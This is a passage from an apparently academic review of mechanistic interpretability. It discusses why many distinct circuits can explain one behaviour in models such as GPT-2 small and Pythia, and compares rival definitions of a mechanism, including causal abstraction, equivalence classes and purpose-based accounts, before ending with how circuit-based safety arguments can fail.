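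The argument only guarantees that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is an assumption. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges, and so at most 2^156 circuits. If each prompt has one score that can take 11 values, 46 prompts give more grid points than there are circuits. A more detailed graph raises this limit, but the proof also requires the edges' effects to add up linearly, which is only roughly true in a real transformer. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that many circuits exist than the theorem is.

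### Circuits that look different but behave alike

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits correspond to differences in function. In their main task, a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They kept this copying rule the same but varied the words, using four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth, mixed condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

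The circuits differed a lot, but mostly for reasons unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, repeating the search on new prompts from the same frequency band produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.385. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the edges common to all five. On average, the added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. If they served a special procedure for rare words, they would have helped mainly on rare words. In all but the smallest model, adding the edges that appeared in at least three conditions was enough to close 99% of the gap between the common edges and a full circuit. The researchers call this *phantom specialization*. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave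 similar results.

The small transformers with two cues, described earlier, show what the same measurements look like when a model really does switch between two rules:

| | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Two cues, small transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The two rules were easy to tell apart because one relied on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Two ways of copying that use the same heads would be much harder to distinguish.

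The 75 circuits are also not quite interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% right on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands got only 72% right on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. If so, the smaller circuits omit parts of the procedure that matter more on harder inputs.

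They also swapped the model's activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, and swaps between frequency bands worked as well as swaps within one. However, the swaps worked best late in the model (at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for instance), where the model may already have computed the answer. This shows that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words, but two different algorithms could produce the same representation.

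### 15,840 analyses of one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who study the same model would report the same thing. He varied seven choices in the analysis of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, including how to score edges, how to ablate the rest of the model and how to choose the circuit's size. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen standard.

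A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread. Mahale measured disagreement with the *flip rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. If six of ten analyses lead to early layers and four to late layers, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, so F is 53%.

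The actual flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, found in 41.1% of analyses, was that the circuit was widely spread and in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it was sparse and in the late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement concerned circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate was still 27.1%, which is high for a question as basic as which third of the model matters.

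He proposes a test of whether such a statement is stable enough to file with a regulator:

1. List every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend.
2. Write a fixed program that turns a circuit into a statement.
3. Run all the settings and find the share, π*, that lead to the most common statement.
4. Accept the statement only if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate.

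With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of analyses would have to agree. The observed 41.1% is far below that.

The test is practical because nobody has to decide which settings are correct. But it measures stability, and a stable statement can be wrong. In Mahale's random baseline, for example, random sets of 1,000 or more edges reach every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, so they always lead to the same statement. A provider who based a statement on random edges would pass at every tolerance. A vague statement is also more likely to pass than a specific one. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to reject a claim, but passing it is only a minimum requirement.

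### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale argues that his circuits aren't interchangeable in Bayat Makou and colleagues' sense. Two of his circuits agreed, on average, on whether they got a sentence right or wrong in 60% of cases. Nearly all of that was what chance would produce. He measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Mahale's value was 0.015.

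But many of his circuits barely perform the task. About a third of them (2,492) have only ten edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was around 51%, no better than chance. Two circuits that perform at chance will disagree about half the time, and neither is a second mechanism for the task.

Ten-edge circuits also account for most of the disagreement that remains between circuits of the same size. The flip rate for same-size pairs is 27.5% when the statement includes size, and Mahale's counts for each size imply that about 87% of those flips come from pairs of ten-edge circuits. The statements would still be unstable without these circuits, because 43–58% of pairs disagreed at each size from 50 to 2,000 edges.

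Mahale's small circuits are so weak partly because of how he searched for them. He used attribution methods, which estimate every edge's importance from gradients and keep the highest-ranked edges, but those edges may not connect into a working circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC, which checks the effect of each removal during the search. When they tried an attribution method on the copying task at the same circuit sizes, it recovered only 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC.

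Mahale's larger circuits are a better test of his argument. At the sizes where accuracy reached 95%, raw agreement rose to 92%, but kappa stayed below 0.05. Because kappa is hard to interpret when mistakes are rare, this is not strong evidence that even good circuits work differently.

Suppose two circuits each get 95 sentences out of 100 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we expect them to agree on 90.5 sentences. If they have one mistake in common, they agree on 92 and kappa is 0.16. If they have none in common, they agree on 90 and kappa is −0.05. Kappa therefore depends on whether a few mistakes coincide. Two circuits could run the same algorithm and still make unrelated mistakes because the search left different minor parts of it out of each circuit. A kappa near zero shows that the circuits aren't functionally equivalent, but it is weak evidence that their algorithms differ.

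Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78–93% of individual examples in the four larger models, but the same arithmetic makes this agreement look less impressive. Circuits for Pythia-1.4B were right about 87% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 77% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies' results on individual examples may therefore differ less than their headline numbers do.

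The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and repeated the search but kept the main analysis settings fixed, while Mahale changed the settings. Zero ablation and resample ablation are different tests of what a circuit can do without, so analysts who choose different methods could get different circuits even from a model with only one algorithm. The tasks may also matter, because copying a sequence has a well-understood two-step mechanism in these models, while the indirect object task involves several groups of heads and their backups.

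Finally, Mahale's statements are about where the behaviour happens, not how the model produces it. "Early layers" and "late layers" contradict each other as locations, but both could refer to parts of one algorithm that starts early and finishes late. His results are a good reason to distrust a single circuit as evidence, but they don't show that GPT-2 small has several algorithms for the task.

### Heads or neurons

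In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) show that the apparent number of circuits also depends on what the researcher counts as a part. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

They measured *consistency* as the share of an example's circuit that also appears in at least half of the circuits for that task. They measured *specificity* by comparing the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing other tasks' circuits.

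| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

When circuits are made of attention heads and MLPs, every example of a task seems to use the same circuit, but other tasks seem to use it too. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were entire MLP layers. Removing these components damages almost anything the model does, so their consistency across examples is weak evidence of how the model performs any one task. When circuits are made of neurons, nearly every example seems to have its own.

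This makes it hard to count algorithms by counting circuits. A model could use the same MLP for different calculations on two examples, or different neurons for the same calculation. The search method can also affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

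Yavuz studied smaller groups of neurons using two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only for the main character. This often changed the model's preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

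He then tested every subset of the 12. Among questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model favored its answer by only a small margin. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the sample is small.

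Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that are each enough. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, but they look like three mechanisms in the first and one in the second. The measured effects were close to additive. Also, Yavuz's subsets can change an answer, which is different from being able to compute it.

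### When many circuits are evidence of many algorithms

Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence by itself that a model contains two algorithms, because a search can return different circuits even when the model has only one. A researcher should first check that both circuits perform well on new examples and that they differ more than circuits from two runs of the same search. The researcher should also use the same task for both circuits, because a simpler rule can be enough for part of a task.

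Running each circuit on the other's inputs can reveal selection, as it did for the two-cue transformers, but it can't detect two algorithms that both work on every input. Carrying and halving both multiply 18 by 5 correctly, and a model that contained both would have two circuits that pass every output test. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine their intermediate steps. For example, a circuit that halves should at some point represent 180, and changing that value should change its answer but not the answer of a circuit that carries.

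Researchers also have to show that both procedures operate in the intact model. A circuit that works when everything else is set to zero might do something different, or nothing useful, when the whole model runs. This is probably true of the three-edge chain.

A researcher could test Chen and colleagues' two sheaves by removing from the full model only the 1,062 edges in A but not B, then only the 1,193 in B but not A, and then both sets. If the sheaves are separate routes whose effects add, each removal should lower the margin, and removing both sets should lower it by roughly the sum of the two drops. A researcher could also run both sheaves on sentences with an extra clause that repeats Mary's name. A sheaf that picks the less frequent name would have no basis for choosing, while one that avoids the subject of the last clause would still answer "Mary". Different answers from A and B on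 those sentences would be much better evidence of two algorithms than their 4.1% overlap.

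## Rival definitions of the model's mechanism

Even a researcher who knew what every component of GPT-2 small does might struggle to name *the* mechanism for the indirect object task. It could be the smallest set of heads that can do the task on its own, or a larger set that includes the backup name movers. It could also be a procedure, such as "remove the repeated name", regardless of which components carry it out.

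Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that a claim about a mechanism should name its *estimand* (the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly), the interventions behind the claim, and the explanations those interventions can't distinguish. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Training a classifier to predict refusals from a layer's activations can establish a correlation. Replacing the activations and measuring the refusal rate gives an average effect. Neither method shows what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

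Researchers often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. For example, activation patching can show that changing some components changes the output on average, but calling those components "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour needs them and that no other components could produce it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and then thirty, and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims.

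Here are six definitions of a model's mechanism for a task, each with a different estimand:

1. **Smallest circuit.** The circuit C with the fewest edges for which |F(M) − F(C)| ≤ ε. F is the score on the task, M is the full model, and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance.
2. **Everything that contributes.** All components v for which there is some set K of other components (possibly empty) such that removing v after K changes the score by more than ε.
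3. **Causal abstraction.** An algorithm whose variables correspond to parts of the network, under a permitted kind of map, so that changing a variable and changing the corresponding part have the same effect on the output.
4. **A mechanism for each input.** A rule that assigns every input an algorithm, where each algorithm causally abstracts the network on its own inputs. The model then has a distribution over mechanisms, given by the share of inputs that each one covers.
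5. **Equivalence class.** The set of all circuits that give the same outputs as the model on the task, including on inputs that nobody used to find them.
6. **Purpose.** Any description that answers stated questions about prediction or control, under stated conditions and to a stated accuracy.

### The smallest circuit or every contributing part

The whole network is always a perfectly faithful circuit, so a circuit can be faithful without explaining anything. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit has to leave out whatever the behaviour doesn't need, and doesn't have to guess the algorithm beforehand. Méloux and colleagues define a closely related measure, *circuit error*, as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree. By that measure, a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes is less faithful than one that repeats them.

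But the smallest circuit can be one that the model doesn't use. In the backup version of the two-route example, a circuit with only route B has the same margin as the full network, because leaving out A activates B. If B has fewer edges than A, B is the smallest faithful circuit, even though it contributes nothing in the intact network. The three-edge chain in GPT-2 small may be a real example.

A defender could require each component to behave the same way in the circuit as in the full model. That would exclude B, which outputs 0 in the full model and 2 in the circuit. If applied strictly, the requirement would also exclude most published circuits, because each component reads from a residual stream that the rest of the model also writes to.

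Defining the mechanism as everything that contributes avoids choosing between A and B. This is the natural definition for someone who wants to know how a model will respond to damage, or what they would have to remove to get rid of an ability. In GPT-2 small, it includes the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers.

If ε is small enough, nearly every component qualifies under this definition, including the MLPs that almost every task relies on. The definition also doesn't distinguish parts that produce the answer from parts that could produce it but don't. Listing active and reserve parts separately helps with the second problem, but the choice of ε is still somewhat arbitrary.

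### Craver's test

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion for drawing this boundary, *mutual manipulability*, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour, on his account, if changing the part can change the behaviour and changing the behaviour can change the part. Neuroscientists test the first condition by damaging or stimulating a brain region and watching what the animal does, and the second by giving the animal a task and recording from the region. Requiring both excludes background conditions. For example, stopping someone's heart stops them reading, but starting to read hardly affects the heart.

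Redundant parts can fail this test. In the backup example, A produces the answer, but it fails because removing it leaves the margin at 1. B stays idle during the task, so removing it has no effect and it fails too. The mechanism would then contain neither route.

Craver recognised that redundancy can hide a part's role. One solution, used in Halpern and Pearl's definition, is to hold other parts at their normal values during the test. This counts A as part of the mechanism but not B. But if researchers may also test B with A removed, B passes too, which brings back the definition that includes everything.

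In a transformer, the other half of the test excludes very few components, because a researcher starts the behaviour by changing the prompt, and that changes the activity of almost every component.

### Causal abstraction, worked on adding three numbers

Researchers using causal abstraction propose an algorithm and check whether the network behaves like it under intervention. This tests a claim about what the network's parts compute, which a list of parts leaves out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the algorithm and the network as two *causal models*, each a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The network's variables are its activations, and its weights determine the rules.

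Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, apply this to a version of GPT-2 small that they fine-tuned to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The model gets every sum right. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers before the third:

P = X + Y

O = P + Z

P is an intermediate variable and O is the output. To compare this algorithm with the network, a researcher needs an *alignment*, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies a function that reads the variable's value from that part. The inputs and output are easy to align because they are tokens, but the researcher has to search for a part of the network that encodes P.

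Networks usually spread a variable such as P over many neurons, so researchers rotate a layer's activity onto a new set of perpendicular axes and assign some number k of those axes to P. This rotation is the *alignment map*.

The test is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching. Take 2 + 3 + 4 as the base input and 5 + 1 + 8 as the source:

1. In the algorithm, compute P on the source, which gives 5 + 1 = 6.
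2. Put that value into the base calculation. The output becomes 6 + 4 = 10.
3. Run the network on the source and record its activity along P's axes.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace its activity along those axes with the recorded values.
5. Check whether the network now outputs 10.

If h is the layer's activity, the replacement in step 4 is

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

R is a matrix whose k rows are P's axes. Multiplying by R gives the position along those axes, and multiplying by Rᵀ converts that position back into activations. Activity in every other direction does not change.

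*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The sum runs over the base–source pairs in a test set D, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't. Perfect abstraction is a stronger condition. It requires that, for every permitted intervention, intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

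Pîslar and colleagues find R with *distributed alignment search*. This method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent so that the swaps produce the algorithm's predicted outputs as often as possible.

Rival hypotheses predict different outputs for the same base and source:

| What P holds | P on the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 12 |
| Y | 1 | 7 |
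| Z | 8 | 13 |
| X + Y | 6 | 10 |
| Y + Z | 9 | 11 |
| X + Z | 13 | 16 |
| X + Y + Z | 14 | 14 |

The search runs separately for each hypothesis and each layer. Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could find axes for X, Y and Z individually. By layer 11, they could find axes only for the complete sum. Between those layers, the hypotheses for X + Y and for Z did better than the other partial accounts, but none was fully accurate. X + Y probably has the advantage because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it can use X but not Z.

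The hypothesis that P holds the complete sum was perfectly accurate at every layer, including the first. That doesn't mean the first layer adds the numbers, because swapping all three inputs gives the source's total whether or not the network has added them yet. Likewise, axes that held X and Y separately would pass every test for X + Y. The evidence that the model has combined the numbers comes from later layers, where the search can no longer find X or Y individually.

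Causal abstraction makes predictions about what happens inside the network, so it can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers. It also doesn't depend on which of many overlapping circuits a search returns. Its main weakness is the map it requires between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal states.

### When the map does the computing

A rotation only redescribes a layer's activity, but nothing in the general definition prevents a researcher from using a far more complicated map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it. The proof relies on five assumptions:

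- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some possible activity that would produce any given output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, such a map can identify the input from the layer's activity, run the algorithm itself, and then choose an activity that makes the later layers output the algorithm's answer. The network contributes little beyond storing the input and producing the output the map selects.

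Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on Pythia language models. They used an algorithm for the indirect object task that first determines which of two orders the names appear in. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. When they used rotations instead, accuracy increased over training roughly as the model learned the task.

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. Most researchers assume that linear maps are enough. In one earlier experiment, a rotation (a linear map) was enough to find an intuitive algorithm in a network that compared two pairs of objects. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal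 variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do.

Sutter and colleagues object that this makes an assumption about how networks store information, which is one of the questions interpretability research is supposed to investigate. If a network stored a variable non-linearly, a linear map could miss it.

Testing the map on new kinds of input is a better safeguard, because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network stores anything. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's own variable for name order should have worked with any names. Their maps did work on new examples with names from training, so an ordinary held-out test set wouldn't have exposed the problem.

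### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a linear map can mislead, because a swap can produce the expected output by activating a *dormant parallel pathway* that normally has no effect on the answer.

Their toy network copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

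Only H3 affects the output in a normal run. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, H1 differs by 4 between the two runs. Swapping activity along the diagonal between H1 and H2 adds half of that difference to each unit. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This looks like a perfect interchange even though H2 is zero on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues check for this by repeating the swap with only the part of the direction that affects the next layer. If the effect shrinks a lot, they suspect an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that this check also rejects H3, the one unit that really carries the signal. Swapping H3 gives 5, but swapping only the part of its direction that affects the next layer gives 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for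 the diagonal direction, so the check can't distinguish the genuine direction from the spurious one in this network.

Wu and colleagues argue more generally that a real variable can vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues' swaps in the MLP layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%, while the model itself got 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard the low IIA as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the logits moved, and logits can move without changing the top answer.

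Wu and colleagues would treat a substantiated dormant pathway as a discovery about the network's causal structure, which is reasonable if the question is what the network could do. But a pathway that is inactive on every real input can't explain the network's normal answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes a related distinction between interventions that produce harmless unusual activity and those that produce unusual activity that undermines claims about the natural mechanism.

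Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens. In four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could see which successful swaps had relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on planted pathways, provided the pathways produced unusual activity in individual units.

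The results were different in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a subject–verb agreement task, but Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the directions that carry the main signal. So the search readily uses dormant pathways if they exist, but they seem rare in the smaller models. The check could still miss a pathway in which each neuron's activity is normal but the combination is unusual.

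### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem that doesn't need a dormant pathway. An English model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Suppose a layer stores gender on one axis, at −3 for the man and +3 for the woman, and controls the verb on another, where −1 gives "is" and any positive value gives "are".

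If the first sentence is the base and the second is the source, they differ by 6 on the gender axis and by 0 on the verb axis. A swap along the diagonal adds 3 to the base's value on each axis. The verb value goes from −1 to 2, so the model outputs "are". A search could therefore find a variable that appears to make verbs plural after female subjects, although the model follows no such rule.

The model normally uses both axes, so the result can resemble a normal run with a plural subject. Liu and Chen's check would probably miss this result, because it detects activity that doesn't occur in normal runs with the same output.

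Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a *parasite feature* whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Rotations can also create one under stricter conditions.

They also found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. The hypothesis was that the model stores whether the last digits produce a carry. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping that variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change reliably, but a map that also stretched and skewed two of the axes could.

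When Sutter and colleagues deleted those two axes, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Deleting two random axes left it at 99.12% on average. The model apparently doesn't need this "carry" variable, although another component could have compensated. This result fits the helix and parallel-path accounts of addition, neither of which needs a carry.

A high IIA is therefore necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient. Researchers should also check whether the model can do the task without the matched directions. They can also compare the direction that separates the inputs with the one that controls the output. For real subject–verb agreement, Sutter and colleagues found that singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, by contrast, the two directions were at right angles.

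### A mechanism for each input

An IIA of 70% could mean that an algorithm correctly describes how the network handles most inputs, or that its description is misleading for all of them. If the network selects between algorithms, no single one can score well on every input. Assigning different algorithms to different inputs could fix this.

In an early version of the idea, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. If even one swap between two inputs failed, the set could not include both. Pîslar and colleagues relax this requirement and use several algorithms at once.

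Their *combined causal model* divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own algorithm. For example, a combined model for the three-number task could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and all three numbers directly when X is larger. On any input, only the variables of the assigned algorithm are active.

Inputs that fit none of the informative algorithms go to the trivial one, which adds everything in a single step and is always accurate. Pîslar and colleagues define the *strength* of a hypothesis as

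strength = 1 − (number of inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / number of all inputs)

Strength trades off against faithfulness. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. If no inputs are assigned to it, strength is 1, but more swaps usually fail.

To build the groups, Pîslar and colleagues test swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, they collect as many inputs as they can while keeping the average success rate above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, then repeat the process on the remaining inputs.

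They also applied this to a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned on true-or-false expressions, a task with 64 possible inputs. At perfect faithfulness, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, whereas one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a faithfulness threshold of 80%, the single algorithms covered all the inputs.

The procedure starts with the best single algorithm and can only add to it, so some improvement was inevitable, and only the size of the gain is evidence. The combinations also don't show that the model has several algorithms. In one combination at layer 7 of the arithmetic model, for example, the model held Y for some inputs and X + Y for others. But it could be running the same algorithm on all inputs and finishing the first addition earlier on some.

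The faithfulness score is also incomplete because it only counts swaps between inputs in the same group. If the groups used different procedures, swaps between groups should fail in predictable ways.

Taken to the extreme, this definition could give every input its own mechanism, which would describe past runs without predicting any new ones. A defender can avoid this by requiring a grouping rule that can be stated in advance and tested on new inputs. That requirement excludes grouping inputs by which swaps happened to work, but it allows the grouping in the two-cue transformers, where the cue in the prompt determines which rule applies.

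### The class of equivalent circuits

When many circuits pass the same tests, choosing one of them as the mechanism can be arbitrary. Treating the whole class of passing circuits as the mechanism avoids the choice and claims no more than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies a quantity "up to an equivalence class" if it is the same for every explanation within a class but differs between classes.

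Grouping circuits by their outputs is a problem because circuits can give the same outputs in different ways. A circuit that multiplies by carrying would belong to the same class as one that multiplies by halving, and so would a circuit that works only when the rest of the model is missing.

Joshi and colleagues suggest a response using the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a new intervention can split a class of circuits that looked identical. If researchers require circuits in the same class to respond alike to changes in their intermediate steps, carrying and halving fall into different classes. This requirement brings the definition closer to causal abstraction and to Sun and Toneva's criterion for equivalent interpretations.

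How fine the classes need to be depends partly on what they are used for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may only require finding a group of directions that together represent a concept. But editing a single fact requires separating the individual elements within that group.

### Whatever serves the purpose

If the right level of detail depends on the use, we might define the mechanism by its use. Joshi and colleagues recount that Neel Nanda and others defended a version of this view in 2025. They argued that researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge their methods by results on them, not by internal measures such as how well a method reconstructs a model's activations.

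This approach fits *explanatory pluralism*, the philosophical view that several explanations of the same thing can be correct because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. The helix and the bag of heuristics may be an example. The heuristics could help an engineer predict which sums a damaged model will get wrong, and the helix could help someone change how the model represents a number.

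Pluralism doesn't cover every disagreement. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the question and the kind of simplification, and still found that different algorithms could explain the same XOR network. On the purpose-based definition, these algorithms can all be the mechanism if they predict equally well. That won't satisfy someone who wants to understand how the network gets its answers.

The best description for predicting a model's behaviour can also differ from the best one for controlling it. A classifier might accurately predict refusals from a direction in the activations, yet pushing the activations along that direction might not reliably change whether the model refuses. A claim to have found the mechanism in this sense is incomplete unless researchers state whether the description is meant for prediction or control.

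Joshi and colleagues mainly object that success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to classifiers that become unreliable on new kinds of text.

A pragmatist can reply by including the new conditions in the purpose. If the goal is to predict refusals on prompts that nobody has written yet, a description that works only on today's prompts fails by the pragmatist's own standard. But nobody can test a description directly on unwritten prompts, so confidence that it will work on them has to come from some account of why it works on existing ones. The other definitions are meant to supply that account.

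### The definitions applied to the five patterns

The table uses the two-route example and treats two outputs as the same if they have the same top answer. For the purpose-based definition, the chosen purpose is to stop the network from answering correctly, so its cells list what someone would have to remove. "A + B" means both routes working together.

The smallest circuit depends on how strict the comparison is. If a circuit also had to match the network's margin, the smallest one under addition or competition would need both routes.

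Causal abstraction gives different results for addition and backup because an interchange changes a route's content without switching the route off. Under addition, B still supports the original answer after a researcher swaps A's content, so an account that mentions only A fails. Under backup, A keeps working after the swap and B stays inactive, so the same account passes.

Only causal abstraction gives a different entry for each of the five patterns, and even under that definition an account that mentions only A passes in both competition and backup. So someone who knows a model's mechanism under only one of the other definitions may not know how its procedures coexist.

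| Definition | Addition | Selection | Competition | Backup | One computation, two descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest circuit | A or B, whichever is smaller | A + B | A | A or B, whichever is smaller | The shared components |
| Everything that contributes | A and B | A and B | A and B | A and B | The shared components |
| Causal abstraction | A + B | An algorithm that chooses A or B | A, with or without B | A | Either description |
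| A mechanism for each input | A + B on every input | A on half, B on half | A on every input | A on every input | Either description, on every input |
| Equivalence class | A, B and A + B | A + B | A and A + B | A, B and A + B | The one shared circuit |
| Purpose (stopping correct answers) | A and B | A and B | A | A and B | The shared components |

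## Safety arguments that rest on a circuit

The choice of definition has practical consequences when someone cites a mechanism as evidence that a model is safe. An argument of this kind has four premises:

1. On the tested inputs, circuit C produces the behaviour.
2. Nothing else in the model produces it.
3. C will also drive the behaviour in use.
4. C is safe.

Therefore, the behaviour is safe in use.

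Researchers usually have direct evidence only for the first premise. They can easily assume the second without stating it, because a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour looks like the whole explanation.

| Premise | What defeats it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. C produces the behaviour | A circuit that works only when the rest of the model is missing | Changing C's intermediate steps in the intact model changes the output as predicted |
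| 2. Nothing else does | Addition | Removing C removes its whole contribution to the margin, and searches of the damaged model find no other route |
| 3. C will drive it in use | Selection; competition, if the rival starts to win; backup, if later training or editing damages C | Tests that resemble use, or a check on each input during use |
| 4. C is safe | A circuit that is harmless on the tested inputs and harmful on others | An account of what C computes that also holds on new kinds of input |

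The fifth pattern, in which one computation has two descriptions, doesn't affect the first three premises but can mislead people about the fourth. The helix and the bag of heuristics may describe the same computation in GPT-J. But people will probably expect a model to be better at adding unfamiliar numbers if they hear that it adds by rotation than if they hear that it uses a bag of heuristics.

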